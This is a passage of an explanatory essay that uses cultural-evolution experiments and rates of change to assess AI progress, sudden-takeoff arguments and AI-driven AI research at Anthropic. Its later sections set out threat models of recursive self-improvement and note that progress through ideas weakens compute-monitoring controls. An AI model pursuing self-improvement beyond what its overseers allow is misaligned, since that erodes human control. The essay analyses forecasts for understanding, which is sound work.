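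The wheel experiment still leaves a role for reasoning, because the students did not place the weights at random. In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex tried to remove that role in two experiments with 900 participants in total. Some participants adjusted a digital version of the wheel and watched it roll on a screen. Others moved four sliders but were not told that the sliders followed the wheel's physics. A third group moved sliders whose rewards the researchers had shuffled at random, so there was nothing to understand.

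Rewards rose along the chains even with shuffled sliders, by about 1.3 pence per person in the first experiment. Participants whose sliders followed the physics earned about 11 pence more per try, but much of that was luck, because people like symmetrical settings and a symmetrical wheel with equal weights always rolls. Saral and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with unequal weights and a prize for the slowest wheel that still reached the bottom. The advantage fell to about 4 pence. Participants who watched the digital wheel did no better than those who moved abstract sliders governed by the same physics.

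The result with shuffled sliders is weaker evidence than it seems, because when rewards are random, people can improve only by trying more settings and keeping the best one. No improvement makes the next one easier to find. Kayaks and bows need improvements that build on each other, so reasoning probably matters more in developing them. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) compared how well people and simple learning programs made virtual objects, and found that human reasoning played an important part in innovation.

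The history of the kayak keel shows how hard it is to separate reasoning from copying. Hunters in West Greenland could not aim guns from their kayaks, because the boats veered off course when they stopped paddling. In 1824 a respected hunter, Jens Reimer, tried to solve the problem by fixing a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of European ships' rudders. The plate was noisy and kept coming loose. Younger hunters made even worse copies and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plates worked, and over the next fifty years hunters refined them into the modern keel.

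### Larger groups, and groups that are partly separate

Derex's team tested the effect of group size in 2013. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes the experiment, in which 366 male students played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a video on making an arrowhead or a fishing net and then had 15 rounds to draw one. Nets earned more but were harder to make. After each round, players could see how the others had done and study one of their methods step by step.

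Larger groups were better at both keeping and improving the two skills. But Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse, arguing that with so many more people they should have kept the net even more often than they did. In *Derex et al. reply*, Derex (2014) instead estimated that a person playing alone would end up drawing arrowheads 80 per cent of the time. On that estimate, the chance that both members of a pair do so is 64 per cent, and the chance that all 16 members of a large group do so is only 3 per cent.

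| Group size | Number of groups | Groups that had given up nets by the last round | Number expected if each player independently has an 80 per cent chance of drawing arrowheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 12 | 1 | 0.3 |

The observed numbers are close to the expected ones, so Andersson and Read's claim that large groups did worse looks wrong. But the table also shows that large groups kept the net mostly because they had more people who might make one. Individual players in larger groups were somewhat more likely to make nets, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This hardly matters for the cultural reply, because if one person in sixteen still has a skill, the others can learn it.

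Other experiments looked at what learners gain from seeing more people's work. In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi gave 80 people jigsaw puzzles. Those who saw three earlier attempts built on them, while those who saw only one did not. Henrich, whose team ran a similar experiment, told Yong in *United We Improve* (2013) that for making complex tools "it's better to be social than smart."

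Groups sometimes make more progress when their members have less contact. In 2016 Derex and Boyd asked groups of six to combine ingredients into virtual remedies, with some discoveries depending on earlier ones. Some groups worked all together, while others split into three pairs and swapped members twice. *Collective minds* reports that the divided groups got further. The pairs kept working on different remedies, which people could combine after a swap, whereas a fully connected group tends to settle early on whatever looks best.

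Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, see the same pattern in the history of the car. Electric cars made up over a third of American production in 1900. After 1908, Ford's petrol-driven Model T displaced them because it was cheap and went further, and for most of a century few people in the United States improved electric cars. However, *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* revisited such network experiments with computer models and found that the best network under some conditions could be the worst under others.

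Historical records suggest that surroundings matter outside the laboratory too. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite a study of American patents from 1880 to 1940 in which people with the same surname produced more patents when they lived in more diverse counties. A shared surname is only a rough stand-in for shared background, and inventive people may have moved to diverse places. The researchers partly dealt with the second problem by using chance factors, such as the route of a new railway, that sent immigrants to some counties and not others.

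### Are some small groups generally more intelligent?

Besides studying skills that people pass on, psychologists have asked whether a group that meets for an afternoon has an intelligence of its own. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single general factor. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues reported a similar factor for groups. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation, and groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. The members' average intelligence only weakly predicted the group's score. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions and shared speaking turns more evenly.

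Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta got a very different result in 2017. In three studies with 312 people, individual intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, and turn-taking made no difference. In 2021, a meta-analysis by Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues pooled 22 studies with more than 5,000 people. It supported a general factor of collective intelligence, and found that how well members worked together predicted this factor better than their individual skill did. The larger sample gives the result considerable weight, though it would be more convincing from researchers with no stake in the original finding.

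Neither result decides between Pinker and Boyd, who disagree about whether able people can do without what they learn from others. Even if clever people always made clever groups in a single session, they would arrive with language, arithmetic and habits of argument that they had learned from others. The case of the Polar Inuit is much better evidence on the disagreement than a negotiation exercise.

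### How far genes set the limit

Humans need particular genes to have this kind of culture, since a chimpanzee couldn't be taught to build a kayak. Pinker predicts that biologists will find many genes that natural selection favoured for their effects on intelligence, language or sociality, and mentions FOXP2, which people need for normal speech. But Henrich would expect much the same, because he thinks culture itself favoured brains that were better at learning from others. We therefore can't use signs of selection in human DNA to decide which view is right.

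Genes also limit how quickly each newcomer can take in what others know. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, measured the effect of this limit with a game in which 570 students invented tools and used them to make totem poles. Some students worked in chains of four, with 25 minutes each. Others worked alone in four 25-minute sessions on different days. Each later session started with a list of the recipes found so far, but the student had to make the tools again before going further.

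The students who came back alone did much better than the chains, and better than groups of two or four given the same total time. By the fourth session, a newcomer in a chain spent 8.7 of the 25 minutes remaking what earlier players had discovered, while a returning student needed only 3.2 minutes despite having more to remake. Groups lost time because members often tried combinations that someone else had already tried.

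This result is a small-scale version of Hawking's worry about the national library. One person who keeps their experience uses the time better than four people who have to learn from each other. Humans have relied on groups anyway because each person has only one lifetime in which to learn. An AI system that kept its skills from one session to the next would not face that limit, so the experiment is less reassuring about human competition with machines than about human groups.

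Genes restrict what one person can learn in a lifetime, but specialisation lets a group's knowledge grow beyond that limit without genetic change. The BaYaka, foragers in central Africa, use 32 medicinal plants, and *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* reports that no individual in the study knew all of them. Specialised knowledge can also disappear suddenly, as it did among the Polar Inuit when the few people who knew how to build a kayak died.

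## How fast culture changes compared with genes and with AI

In his 1996 lecture, Hawking counted bits and estimated that written knowledge changes about a million times faster than DNA. Anthropologists also assumed that culture changes faster than genes, but until 2012 their evidence was mostly anecdotal and conflicting. Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, while biologists in the Galapagos can see finches' bodies change from one year to the next.

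### Artefacts and animals in the same unit

Biologists measure such changes in darwins. The rate in darwins is

(ln x₂ − ln x₁) / Δt

where x₁ and x₂ are the average sizes of something at the start and end, and Δt is the time between them in millions of years. One darwin is growth by a factor of e, about 2.7, in a million years.

Suppose the average length of arrowheads grows from 40 mm to 44 mm in a century. The natural logarithm of 44/40 is 0.0953 and a century is 0.0001 million years, so the rate is 953 darwins. Houses that grew from 20 metres to 22 in the same century would have the same rate, because only the proportional change matters.

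*The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compares 573 such rates for artefacts, including arrowheads, cooking pots, clay pipes and longhouses, with 503 rates for the bodies of living and fossil wild animals. The artefacts averaged 4,709 darwins and the animals 3,187, but these averages are misleading because the rate depends on the time between measurements.

If arrowheads average 40 mm one year, 42 mm the next and 40 mm the year after, the first year alone gives a rate of about 48,800 darwins, and the two years together give zero. Longer intervals include more of these reversals. Size is also limited, because an arrowhead that is too long is useless, while the time in the formula can grow indefinitely. *An integrated model of gene-culture coevolution of language mediated by phenotypic plasticity* illustrates the exception, a trait that moves steadily in one direction and so shows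 the same rate over any interval.

Perreault therefore fitted a line to each set of rates and compared artefacts with animals over equal intervals.

| Time between measurements | Artefacts | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| About a month | 76,104 darwins (1% change) | 76,104 darwins (1% change) |
| One year | 21,989 darwins (2.2%) | 14,707 darwins (1.5%) |
| 1,000 years | 349 darwins (42%) | 61 darwins (6%) |

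Artefacts change about 1.5 times as fast as animals over a year, and nearly six times as fast over a thousand years. The gap grows because artefacts keep moving away from where they started, while animals tend to stay near their starting point. Over a period a thousand times longer, the total change on the logarithmic scale is about 16 times as large for artefacts but only about 4 times as large for animals.

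A sixfold lead is tiny next to Hawking's figure of a million, but it understates how much faster culture changes than human genes, because many of the animals breed much faster than people. When Perreault left out the fossils and recalculated the rates as change per generation, taking a human generation as 20 years, artefacts changed faster at every interval. Some of the quick changes in animals may also reflect food or weather rather than genes. Archaeologists can't easily tell a sudden change in a people's pots from the arrival of a different people, so the fastest cultural changes are probably missing from the record.

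The bigger weakness is that size is a poor measure of ability. Perreault's highest rate, 614,969 darwins, comes from the length of iron and steel arrowheads in Saskatchewan. The change from stone to metal surely mattered more to hunters than any change in length, but it doesn't count because Perreault could use only traits measured along one dimension. He also warned that the results might not extend to social norms, institutions or the performance of information technology.

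### Songs, novels, cars and moths

In 2020 Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues measured modern culture and found that it changed no faster than some animals. Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* lists their material:

- 17,094 songs from the American charts, 1960 to 2010
- 2,210 car models sold in the United States, 1950 to 2010
- 2,203 American, Irish and English novels, 1840 to 1890
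- 170,577 clinical articles from the *British Medical Journal*, 1960 to 2008

Researchers tracked scores of cultural traits, such as loud guitars in songs, the wheelbase of cars, and grief and sorrow as a topic in novels. On the whole, these changed about as fast as biological traits in Darwin's finches, two kinds of moth and a snail.

Leroi's explanation is that tastes tend to come back. Guitar rock drops out of the charts for a while, then sounds fresh again, and musicians who still know how to play it bring it back. Listeners want something a little new but not too new, so music can change a lot from year to year but not much over fifty years.

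Much of the disagreement with Perreault comes from the choice of animals. Biologists had studied these species because they hoped to see evolution happen within decades, so the species probably evolve at close to the upper limit for animals, whereas Perreault's sample was much broader. Perreault also objected, in Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), that the animals have a new generation about once a year. Moths go through about twenty generations for each human one, so if human bodies changed as much per generation, they would take about twenty years to change as much as moths do in one. A style of music that changes as fast as moths is therefore changing much faster than human genes.

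Leroi accepted that even the slowest-changing of the cultural objects had changed faster than human biology. He still thought the comparison was fair because a hit song inspires other songs within about a year, which gives songs a generation time like a moth's. That reasoning suits a study of how songs evolve, but the slowness argument is about humans, so Perreault's position is stronger here.

The measured rate of change also depends on which traits are chosen. Doctors in 2008 wrote about many of the same subjects as doctors in 1960, so a count of topics shows little change even where treatment improved enormously. Lambert and colleagues also had no data on computers or phones, which Leroi expected to show very fast evolution. Their study is good evidence that tastes and topics change slowly, but it provides little evidence about how quickly people become able to do new things.

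### Counting learning steps

The AI researcher Quintin Pope arrived at a much larger number by counting learning instead of artefacts. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimated that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution, as part of an argument that human evolution is a poor guide to AI takeoff. The estimate works like this:

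1. A brain updates itself at least twice a second. Twenty years contain about 631 million seconds, so one person's brain makes about 1.26 billion updates in a generation.
2. People pass on one part in 10,000 of what they learn, which leaves about 126,000 updates.
3. Genetic evolution makes one update per generation, so culture is about 126,000 times faster, or roughly 100,000.

Pope considers two updates a second a conservative estimate and thinks a brain probably learns more from one update than evolution does from one generation. But the share of learning that people pass on is an assumption, and the result is proportional to it. If people passed on one part in a million, culture would be only about 1,260 times faster, and if they passed on one part in a hundred, it would be 12.6 million times faster. Treating a whole generation of natural selection as one step is also rather arbitrary,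 since selection can act on many genes at once.

The main problem with the estimate is that it counts learning steps rather than gains in ability, and better inputs would not fix that. A child learning to speak goes through a vast number of updates but may add nothing new to the language. The Polar Inuit presumably kept learning at the usual two updates a second during the forty years they had no kayaks. Pope's calculation explains well why culture *can* be so much faster than genes, because it shows how much learning dies with each person when nobody passes it on. But since it doesn't measure gains in ability, it doesn't conflict with Perreault's much smaller ratio.

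### How fast AI is improving

The research group Epoch AI regularly estimates how quickly AI is getting cheaper and more capable. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests for AI) in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. They found that this price fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model achieved the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

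How fast prices fall depends on the test and on how long ago AI first reached the score. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on the game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold in mathematics. When AI first reaches a given score, the price of that score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is only 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, while an earlier analysis by Epoch AI found falls of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score.

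Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of AI capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The best score has since risen about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. The trend predicted a score of about 168 by then, so the model was roughly five months ahead of it.

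The amount of AI that people can run is also growing. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, while capacity for running AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, grew much faster. In Henrich's model, this would be growth in population, not in skill.

### Why the numbers don't fit on one scale

A falling AI price can be expressed in darwins, but comparing it with Perreault's rates for artefacts means comparing the price of an answer with physical measurements such as the length of an arrowhead. The natural logarithm of 13 is about 2.56, so a 13-fold fall in one year is about 2.6 million darwins, more than a hundred times the yearly rate for the artefacts. A price can also fall without AI learning to do anything new. The science example was meant to compare prices at the same level of performance, and the cheaper model matched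 the old score of 75 per cent.

Epoch AI's index can't be converted into darwins. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the index, which places AI models and benchmarks on the same scale. A model should score about 50 per cent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, more on an easier one and less on a harder one. Because only the gap between capability and difficulty matters, the index would fit the test results equally well if 100 were added to every number. Epoch AI therefore had to fix the scale, and according to Globaia, which charts the index, it did so by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

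On that scale, a year's progress from 150 to 164 is a rise of 9 per cent, or about 89,000 darwins. If Epoch AI had given the same two models scores of 0 and 20, the same progress would run from 20 to 34, a rise of 70 per cent, or about 531,000 darwins. Neither figure is meaningful because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C because zero on the Celsius scale is arbitrary.

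The length of task that AI can complete looks like a more promising measure, because hours have a true zero. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score predicted fairly well how long a human would need for the tasks the model could do, and that this length was doubling about every five months. But benchmark tasks are tidier than most work, so task lengths based on them can give the wrong speed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths estimated from Epoch AI's index with data on how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks AI could handle in practice at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Naam also found that task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from benchmarks had predicted.

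There is also a dispute about how to count time. *Cultural Evolution as a Non-Stationary Stochastic Process* (2016) proposes measuring cultural change by the number of contacts between people instead of in years. Modern culture would then look much slower, because so many more people now exchange ideas. This measure may well help explain why culture has sped up, but it doesn't help judge whether culture can keep up with AI, because that depends on how much change happens in a given number of years. Similarly, a company can lose its customers to a faster rival in two years, however few meetings its staff held in that time.

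### What a contest of speeds can settle

None of these measures supports the slowness argument's second premise, that human ability improves only as fast as biology allows. Perreault and Leroi disagree about which animals to use, but both conclude that culture changes faster than human genes. This doesn't show that culture changes fast enough to keep up with AI.

The fairest comparison available is between AI and other technologies, because it measures both by price. Roodman and Bye report that AI is getting cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing did, six times as fast as computing, 18 times as fast as lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as electricity in the century up to 1973. These multiples only make sense as ratios of logarithmic rates, and darwins are logarithmic rates too. On that reading, the price of electricity fell by about 5 per cent a year and that of batteries by about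 13 per cent. All these technologies are products of human culture, and some were among its quickest successes, so AI's lead over them is impressive.

Perreault found that rates measured over short periods tend to look high, which calls for some caution in comparing AI's record of about five years with electricity's record of a century. The effect should be weaker for prices that keep falling than for arrowheads, whose sizes go up and down. Even so, a 13-fold yearly fall is unlikely to last for a century.

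The weaker premise from the start of the dispute, that human ability grows more slowly than AI's even with culture's help, therefore looks true for at least some tasks. Suppose a chemist charges $60 an hour and can answer four of the PhD-level questions in that time, or $15 a question. Better schools or textbooks won't cut that price to a fraction of a cent in 18 months. If the chemist's whole job is answering such questions, the chemist can no longer compete with AI.

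But the chemist can also buy the answers at AI's price and spend the hour deciding which reactions are worth trying. The fall in price then makes the chemist more productive, and faster progress in AI is good news as long as a chemist is still needed to make those decisions. We can't work out how long that will be from darwins or benchmark scores. These studies also don't measure how quickly governments and firms change, which could matter more to the chemist's future than how quickly arrowheads, pop songs or computers do.

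## What human prehistory says about AI takeoff

Research on culture also bears on the slowness argument's first premise, that an AI matching human ability will redesign itself faster and faster. No AI has yet done this without people, so researchers have looked for a precedent, usually the rise of humans.

Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor several million years ago. Human brains are now three to four times as large as chimpanzee brains but seem to work in much the same way. Yet humans have landed on the moon, while chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks. If a modest change to its brain gave one ape so much power in so short a time, a modest change to an AI system might make it much more powerful just as quickly. Companies can also enlarge an AI system far more quickly than evolution enlarged the brain.

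The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of a sudden takeoff, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the most influential reply to the argument from chimpanzees.

### What evolution selected for

Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology or for building up a culture. A chimpanzee leaves more offspring by finding fruit and getting on with its group. Teaching its neighbours to crack nuts mostly benefits the neighbours, and selection acts on individuals. Evolution may therefore have passed over simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at culture. When one line of apes began to gain from such changes, its power rose abruptly. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (Ngo, 2020) quotes this reply at length and then criticises it.

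AI companies, by contrast, always want their systems to be more useful, so they should adopt each improvement as it becomes available. Christiano points out that features nobody is trying to improve often change abruptly. For instance, a phone maker that had never tried to make its phones waterproof might release a fully waterproof one within a year, but it couldn't double the battery life that quickly, because its engineers have been working on batteries all along.

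Steady progress can still be very fast. According to AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within four years before it ever doubles within one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times the normal rate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares gradual takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. In the forecast it discusses, AI goes from being able to do a fifth of human jobs, by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

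### Why other animals have so little culture

Ngo objects that evolution may not have overlooked anything, since perhaps culture was no use to chimpanzees or was too difficult for them. Ngo considers three explanations and gives a rough probability that each is the most important.

| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's probability | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is not very useful until a species is clever and sociable enough | 40% | Abilities may jump once AI passes a threshold |
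| Culture would be useful, but evolution does not select for it directly | 45% | Christiano is right, and developers can avoid the jump |
| Cultural skills are too complex for less clever species to acquire | 15% | New abilities may come quickly once AI has the skills they depend on |

Lewis and Laland's work on copying gives some support to the idea of a threshold. Skills last much longer once copying is nearly perfect, so a species whose members gradually become more careful learners could suddenly start to benefit from culture. The case for an evolutionary oversight rests on the fact that language needs both a speaker and a listener. An ape born with a gift for speech gains nothing if no one understands it, and a listener risks being deceived. But Ngo observes that animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation despite such problems, often by starting within families.

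To decide between these explanations, Ngo imagined always breeding the monkeys that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano would expect the monkeys to progress much more smoothly than humans did. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a jump like the human one. The disagreement is hard to settle with evidence because nobody will run the experiment.

Ngo also doubts that AI developers are so much better than evolution at spotting improvements, and gave only a 30 per cent chance that they would continually pursue every simple and powerful change. The field neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems, for years after an influential book criticised them. Developers also set up a training process that adjusts these networks automatically, rather than designing them in detail. They understand the result poorly, so they could easily miss something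 important.

A reader replied that even clumsy developers would make steady progress if they always judged AI by its usefulness, because progress depends on what developers aim for rather than how skilled they are. That seems right where usefulness is easy to measure. But developers often train AI on whatever they can score and hope that other abilities follow. An ability nobody aimed for could then appear abruptly, as culture did.

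Mathematics now provides some evidence. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) notes that in 2023 AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 it could solve hardly any problems in a high school competition, in 2025 it won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 it solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Companies were aiming at mathematics throughout, and AI passed through the stages in between, as Christiano would predict. But in about three years it went from primary school sums to problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve, so this smooth progress gave people little extra time to prepare.

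Patel also gives an example of the kind of oversight Ngo meant. The transformer, the design behind current language models, dates from 2017, although many researchers had already worked on its central idea. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier. So AI researchers do overlook powerful ideas, but by his estimate they missed this one for only a couple of years, whereas on Christiano's account evolution went millions of years without selecting for culture.

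### Learning that dies with the learner

Pope attributes the human jump to the ability to pass on learning. Most animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die. The next generation gets slightly different genes and has to learn everything again. Once human ancestors could pass on even a small part of what they learned, knowledge began to build up from one generation to the next. Brains had already been learning for millions of years, so they did not have to improve suddenly for knowledge to accumulate.

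According to Pope, AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. They put most of their computing power into one large model, and everything it learns in training stays in it. They don't train millions of small models, delete them all and slightly adjust the design of the next batch. Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars exploded because it used landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers can learn nothing from this except not to use landmines.

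Pope's evidence that AI improves smoothly is that OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the computing power. This is good evidence about enlarging a known design, but it doesn't show what happens when somebody finds a better one.

Pope wrote in 2023 that each leading model used far more computing power than the last, so even perfect reuse of all the computing done for earlier models would not speed up progress much. That matters less now that most of the recent growth in capability comes from better algorithms (designs and training methods), according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models used no more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) describes this as bad news for treaties that would control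 AI by monitoring large computer clusters. If progress depends mainly on ideas, it could speed up sharply when something starts producing ideas faster.

The larger gap in Pope's argument concerns what happens after training. A model can learn a lot about a company's code or a customer's habits while working on a task, but that learning disappears when the task ends unless something saves it. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) says that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. This looks like the bottleneck Pope describes in animals, where millions of learners start again from the same point. Companies do reuse some of what a model learns on tasks when they train the next one. But if much of it is lost, a method for keeping it could produce a jump for the same reason Pope gives for the human one.

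Pope is also more confident about the cause of the human jump than the evidence justifies. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* points out that humans have evolved for about ten thousand generations in surroundings that culture had already changed. A trait that makes modern humans unusual, such as children's capacity to absorb knowledge, may therefore be a result of culture rather than its cause.

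### How the same science supports a jump

Models of cultural evolution can also support the case for a sudden takeoff. Henrich argues that human ancestors had to cross a "fitness valley" to reach cumulative culture. A brain that is good at learning from others needs a lot of food, which is wasted if the others know nothing worth learning. But a species can't accumulate knowledge worth learning without such brains, so most species never cross the valley. Once a species does, more knowledge gives better learners a greater advantage, and they accumulate still more knowledge.

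AI might have a similar valley, in which early improvements add little value. An AI research assistant that gets one step in ten wrong will finish a 50-step project without a mistake about once in 200 attempts, so it is worth almost nothing to its employer. If it gets one step in a hundred wrong, it will finish without a mistake about 60 per cent of the time, and the employer can start giving it projects whose results feed into later ones. The assistant's value may therefore rise sharply even if its error rate falls steadily.

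However, Henrich thinks human ancestors crossed their valley well over a million years ago, and they had no writing for most of the time since. If this was a takeoff, it lasted tens of thousands of generations. The comparison supports the idea of a feedback loop that starts slowly and speeds up, but it doesn't show whether an AI version would take a weekend or a decade.

Yudkowsky separately argues that one AI could combine what humans must spread across a civilisation. This might matter because of how the burden of a brain grows with its size. The simulations in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* made that burden rise with the square of brain size. If each discovery needs one unit of brain, a single brain that can make ten discoveries has a burden of 10², or 100. Ten brains that each have one unit for discovering and another for copying have a burden of 2² each, or 40 in total, which is less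 than the single brain's. But if the burden rises only in proportion to size, as it roughly does for AI models, it is 10 for the single brain and 20 for the group.

On this view, culture is partly a way round limits that AI doesn't share, such as expensive brains and short lives. An AI doctor could have read the literature of every specialism, whereas a hospital has to employ a cardiologist and a neurologist and get them to talk. This is a strong answer to anyone who thinks AI cannot threaten humans until it has built a society of its own. But knowledge often comes from trying things in the world, and a single system that has read everything still has to wait for the results. The partly separated groups in Derex and Boyd's experiment also made more progress than groups that shared everything, so putting all knowledge in one place may have drawbacks.

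### AI research by AI

Pope accepts that takeoff could still be fast, through two feedback loops unrelated to the human bottleneck. AI could do AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around the time AI contributes more than people do. AI could also collect its own training data, for example by running biology experiments and learning from the results much faster than human scientists can.

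Pope expects both loops to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, and easier to manage because researchers can study early versions. This is only slightly reassuring, because Pope estimates that culture was about 100,000 times faster than genes. A hundredfold speedup in AI research would be far less abrupt than that, but a year of research at the current pace would still take less than four days.

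Patel thinks AI research suits AI even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding, and AI is still poor at asking deep new questions. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model smarter, and they can find that out by experiment. An AI that keeps trying combinations of known ideas could make a lot of progress without any new theory.

The first loop has begun. Patel reports that Claude led more than 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. It adds that AI cannot yet develop its own successor unaided and that reaching that point is not inevitable.

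Producing more code does not necessarily speed up research. Kwa, of the testing organisation METR, considers what happens if engineers cannot speed up the rest of their work. If an engineer spends half the day writing code and the other half on meetings and decisions that every piece of code requires, even instant coding can only double the output. An eightfold increase therefore means either that AI has also taken over much of the other half, or that engineers now produce a lot of code they would not have thought worth writing before.

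METR spent three months inside Anthropic to measure the effect on progress. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it was open to several interpretations.

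If AI really has doubled the pace, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

1. Capability grows through better algorithms and more computing power. If each used to provide half the growth and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
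2. Better algorithms take both researchers' work and experiments. If these matter equally and experiments don't increase, tripling the pace takes nine times as much work, and doubling it takes four times as much.
3. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more work. That brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate the speed-up at about twelve times, but people are not very good at judging how much faster a new tool makes them.

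Other causes could explain much of the acceleration. METR attributes 80 per cent of it to AI, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get faster will also buy more computing power for their experiments. Once that extra computing power is counted, AI's share falls below half. In the formula Tadepalli uses, multiplying research labour by ten makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, while multiplying both labour and computing power by ten makes it ten times as fast. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing power at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

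In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist offered another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which is that Anthropic may have adopted the training used for reasoning models later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI researchers for that. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later. The objection is serious because it fits the public data without any feedback loop, and outsiders cannot check the redacted evidence against it.

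### Whether the loop speeds up or fades

A feedback loop doesn't have to produce explosive growth, but it can. Suppose that AI's ability takes 12 months to double, and that each doubling makes research twice as fast but the next one needs 1.5 times as much research. The second doubling then takes 9 months, the third takes 6.75, and any number of doublings takes less than 48 months in total. The pattern would have to break before then, but growth would be explosive for a while.

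Now suppose that experiments matter as much as labour and don't increase. Doubling the labour then speeds research up by a factor of only 1.41. The second doubling takes 12.7 months and the third takes 13.5, so progress slows down. AI is still helping, but the work gets harder faster than AI speeds it up. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a modest change in the role of experiments can turn an explosion into a gradual slowdown. More spending on computers could restore the explosion.

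Some ideas also become worthwhile only in very large training runs, so AI researchers limited to small experiments would miss them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by a tenth in a small run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. Davidson thinks this makes an explosion through software alone only slightly less likely. AI companies have not published the data that would settle the matter.

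Forecasters differ accordingly on how fast AI will advance. Patel, who earlier in 2026 would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gave a more than 50 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Ege Erdil gave around 20 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

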